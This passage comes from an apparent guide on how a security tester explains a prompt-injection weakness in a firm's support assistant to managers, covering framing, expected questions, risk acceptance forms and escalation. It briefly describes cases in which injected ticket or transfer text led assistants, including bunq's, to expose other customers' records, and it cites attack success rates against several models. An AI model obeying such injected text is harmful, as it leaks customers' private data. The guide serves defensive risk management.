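A default is what happens if nobody chooses. Setting one is a common kind of nudge, which is a change to how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. A large meta-analysis put the average effect of nudges at d = 0.43, but researchers tend to publish successful experiments more often than failures, and estimates that correct for this are much lower. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) estimated 0.04 in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, and another team estimated −0.01, according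 to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that an average over such different studies is meaningless. The tester can't use any of these figures to predict how strongly a default would influence Helen.

The default still matters because it determines what happens to customers' records if nobody answers. Currently, the assistant would launch with the lookup on. The firm could adopt a rule that a feature with a known serious weakness stays off until somebody signs for it. The tester can suggest this rule but has no authority to impose it, so in the memo to Helen, the tester promises only to ask Paul.

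### When framing becomes manipulation

The alternatives to the preferred option can also affect the choice. In consumer experiments, adding an option that was plainly worse than one of the others made people more likely to choose the better of the two. People also tend to favour a middle option. Both effects are more likely when people are unsure what they want, as a product manager may be when first hearing about an attack.

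Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, complained in memoirs excerpted in Time's *Crisis and Confrontation* that a typical government department, if forced to present options, puts its favourite between "two absurd alternatives". A president who knew nothing could satisfy every department by always picking the second of three. Kissinger competed with those departments for influence, so his account may be unfair to them. He also saw a danger in presenting only one recommendation, because a president who rejects it has nothing to put in its place.

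The tester could easily have used the departments' trick by offering Helen a choice between keeping the lookup off, launching with no protection, and postponing the whole assistant until the limit was ready. Postponing everything would protect the records no better than switching off the lookup, and the firm would lose the rest of the product in the meantime. Nobody would want that option, and it would serve only to make the recommendation look moderate.

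The option to launch with no limit belongs in the memo, even though the tester thinks it is a bad idea, because that is what will happen if nobody acts. The option to build the limit while the lookup stays on also belongs there, because a sensible colleague might prefer it, and leaving it out would have made the recommendation look much stronger than it is.

No presentation is completely neutral, since one option has to come first and a recommendation is an attempt to influence the reader, though an open one. A useful test is whether the tester could tell Helen why each option is on the list and would help carry out whichever one the firm chose. An absurd alternative fails this test because it would stop influencing Helen once she learned why it was there.

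The engineer can also invite the reader to disagree. The Louisiana Office of Technology Services' *Risk Acceptance Form* asks managers whether they agree with the risk and with the recommendation, and whether they can propose more effective options. Helen may know of an option the tester missed.

### Questions to expect

If asked whether this has happened to anyone, the tester can answer that it happened to the firm's own assistant in a test, and that researchers used a two-cent transfer to manipulate the assistant of the bank bunq, which has since fixed the flaw. The tester knows of no criminal who has stolen records from a support assistant this way. If Helen asks what a real attack would look like, the tester can say that it may not contain an obvious command. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble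 social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people.

An executive may ask whether the model's supplier can fix the problem. The supplier can make prompt injection much harder. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from a test in which attackers had up to 15 attempts and succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 5.5% against its predecessor and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. These figures come from Anthropic's own report on the model, although the security firm Gray Swan designed the 15-attempt test.

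A firm could therefore reduce its risk considerably by choosing a different model. But a customer can send more than 15 tickets, and none of these tests involved the firm's assistant. Neither Schneier nor David C expects a complete fix. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI also doubts there will be one. The tester can tell Helen: "A better model would make leaks rarer, and we can try our ticket on one this week. It could still open every customer's records, so we need the limit as well."

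If asked "Can we launch now and fix it later?", the tester can say yes to launching with the lookup off. The answer is less clear with the lookup on, and the tester should say that the two choices are practically equal on these figures. At $244,000 a year, three weeks of exposure would cost about $14,000 on average, with about a 1.6% chance of a leak in that time. Keeping the lookup off for those three weeks costs $15,000 in employees' time.

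The figures leave out the main reasons to keep the lookup off. They include no fine, and the firm already knew about the weakness. Customers would also bear part of the harm without sharing in the $15,000. Work planned for "later" often happens much later, as it did with Microsoft's Recall. Once the lookup is on and customers like it, the engineer's three weeks of work will have to compete with new features.

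When asked "How sure are you?", the tester should answer separately for each claim. They are certain that the assistant can send out another customer's records, because they have seen it happen. They are fairly confident that the limit would prevent most leaks, since ordinary code does the checking. They are unsure how often anyone would attack. But the limit would still pay for itself if the estimated yearly loss were seven times too high, so Helen doesn't have to believe the estimate to approve the work.

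### After a yes

Approval alone does not make the assistant safer, because the decision still has to be carried out. Only half of the decisions that Nutt followed were still in full use after two years. Decisions carried out by order did worst, with 35% in full use, compared with 73% when managers had involved the people affected. These are correlations, but they give the tester a reason to bring in the sign-in team and the head of support before the engineer starts.

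On the day Helen agrees, the tester sends her a short note with the decision, her name, the engineer's name and the expected finishing date. When the work is done, the tester resubmits the original ticket, then tries new wordings and several accounts. The lookup comes back only after the tester has run these tests and Paul has accepted the remaining risk.

### The risk acceptance record

Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to live with a risk. The record includes the name of the person accepting the risk, the reason and a review date. The firm needs a record for whatever risk remains after the limit is in place. If Helen had refused the request, the firm would have needed one for the much larger risk of launching without the limit. Several American universities publish their risk acceptance forms and rules, which a company can adapt.

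The University of Wisconsin System's *Risk Acceptance Form* (2020) asks for a justification and for any compensating control, which is a protection used in place of the required one. It also asks whether the residual risk is higher than, lower than or the same as the risk with the required protection. Queens College's *Risk Acceptance Form* (2023) is stricter and doesn't allow full approval without a compensating control. A firm following that rule could not simply accept the risk of launching the assistant unchanged.

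Paul's record might look like this:

| Entry | Support assistant |
|---|---|
| Risk | Someone who steals a customer's password, or finds a fault in the new check, could obtain customers' records through the assistant |
| Estimated loss | About $24,000 a year on average. A single leak could cost more than $600,000 |
| Reason for accepting it | The lookup is worth about $260,000 a year to the firm |
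| Protection in place | The limit to the signed-in customer's records, and an alert for refused lookups |
| Accepted by | Paul Dean |
| Reviewed by | The CISO |
| Signed | 12 March |
| Expires | After one year, or earlier if one of the events below occurs |
| Events that reopen it | A new permission, a new source of data, a new model, or a real attack |

The risk owner, never the tester, should sign the acceptance. Under the University of Cincinnati's *Risk Acceptance* policy, the business owner accepts the risk and the security office approves the acceptance. The Queens College form has lines for the project owner, the department chair, the dean, the CISO and the provost, among others. So many signatures ensure that senior people have seen the risk, but each signer may assume that someone else examined it carefully. It is clearer for one person to accept the risk and the others to confirm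 that they have read the record.

The University System of New Hampshire's *Risk Acceptance Standard* makes the department that accepts a risk pay for any incident that results. It may also require more senior signatures as the possible loss grows, and the CISO can revoke an acceptance at any time. Having to pay for incidents might have led Microsoft's product team to take Andrew Harris's warning more seriously. Making the department pay works only if its budget can cover the loss, and it doesn't help customers whose data has leaked.

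An acceptance should expire, because otherwise it will still be in force after the people who understood it have left. UW System (2020) requires departments to review, update and resubmit each form at least once a year while the acceptance is in force. If Paul had allowed the lookup to stay on during the engineer's work, a six-week limit would have been better than a year, because the developers expect to need six weeks at most.

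Some changes to the product require a new decision before the expiry date. Vissers and Van hamme point out that the risk grows with what an assistant can do, and that every untrusted source of data it reads gives attackers another way in. If the firm lets the assistant issue refunds or read attachments, the risk Paul accepted will no longer match the product. The easiest way to catch such changes is to ask, on the form developers fill in for each release, whether the release changes what the assistant can read or do.

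### After a no, or no answer

When a decision maker refuses, the engineer should ask for the reason before arguing. Helen might say the only available engineer is working on a legal deadline. The tester could then ask for a later start with the lookup still off. If Helen says the lookup has to be on for launch day, the question goes to Paul, because she can't accept that risk for the firm herself.

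If Helen doesn't reply, the tester should act sooner, because the launch date keeps approaching. The tester should speak to her in person a day or two before the deadline, since she may not have read the memo. If the deadline passes without a decision, the tester tells her they are taking the question to Paul and sends him the same memo, adding one line to explain that nobody has decided. Rewriting the memo to sound more alarming would make Helen look careless and give Paul different facts from the ones she received.

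Telling Helen first also avoids embarrassing her. Proudfoot and Madnick's *Insights on Cybersecurity Governance and Risk Management for Boards of Directors* quotes a director who advised, "Don't show up the CEO", and recommended raising problems outside the meeting. The same director had once ignored this advice and told a board meeting that the company's security was "quite good, but not great", and everyone took it well. Speaking privately is a sensible first choice, but an engineer should not keep to it if that means nobody decides before the launch.

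If Paul doesn't answer either, the tester asks the CISO to take the matter higher. Large companies usually have an established route for this. One CISO told Opdenbusch and colleagues that all security material passes through an executive risk committee before it reaches the board. Going straight to the board would often be too slow because directors have little time. One non-executive director estimated that 16 hours a year were available for overseeing an entire company.

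The tester should go to the CISO at once if someone is already using the weakness, or if a manager has accepted a risk beyond their authority. If Paul understands the risk, has the authority to accept it and signs the record, the tester should stop escalating, even if they would have chosen differently. They can raise it again when the record expires or one of the listed events occurs. Any request to hide the weakness from customers or a regulator should go to the firm's lawyers.

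### Signs that the explanation worked

The easiest way to check that listeners understand the choice is to ask them to put it in their own words, because nodding and praise for a clear presentation prove very little. Helen has understood if she says, "We launch on time, but for three to six weeks people have to answer the tickets that need records." If she says, "So you've blocked the attack", the tester has to explain again, even if she has already approved the work.

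A few days later, the tester can look for a decision with a name and a date on it. After a month or two, they can check whether the engineer delivered the limit and it passed the retest. A failure at this stage may have nothing to do with the explanation, because the sign-in team might have been too busy.

A refusal can also mean that the explanation worked. If Paul can say what might leak, roughly what it could cost and why he still wants the lookup on, he has made an informed decision. An approval from someone who thinks the limit will end prompt injection is less reliable, because that person may agree to give the assistant a new permission the next month.
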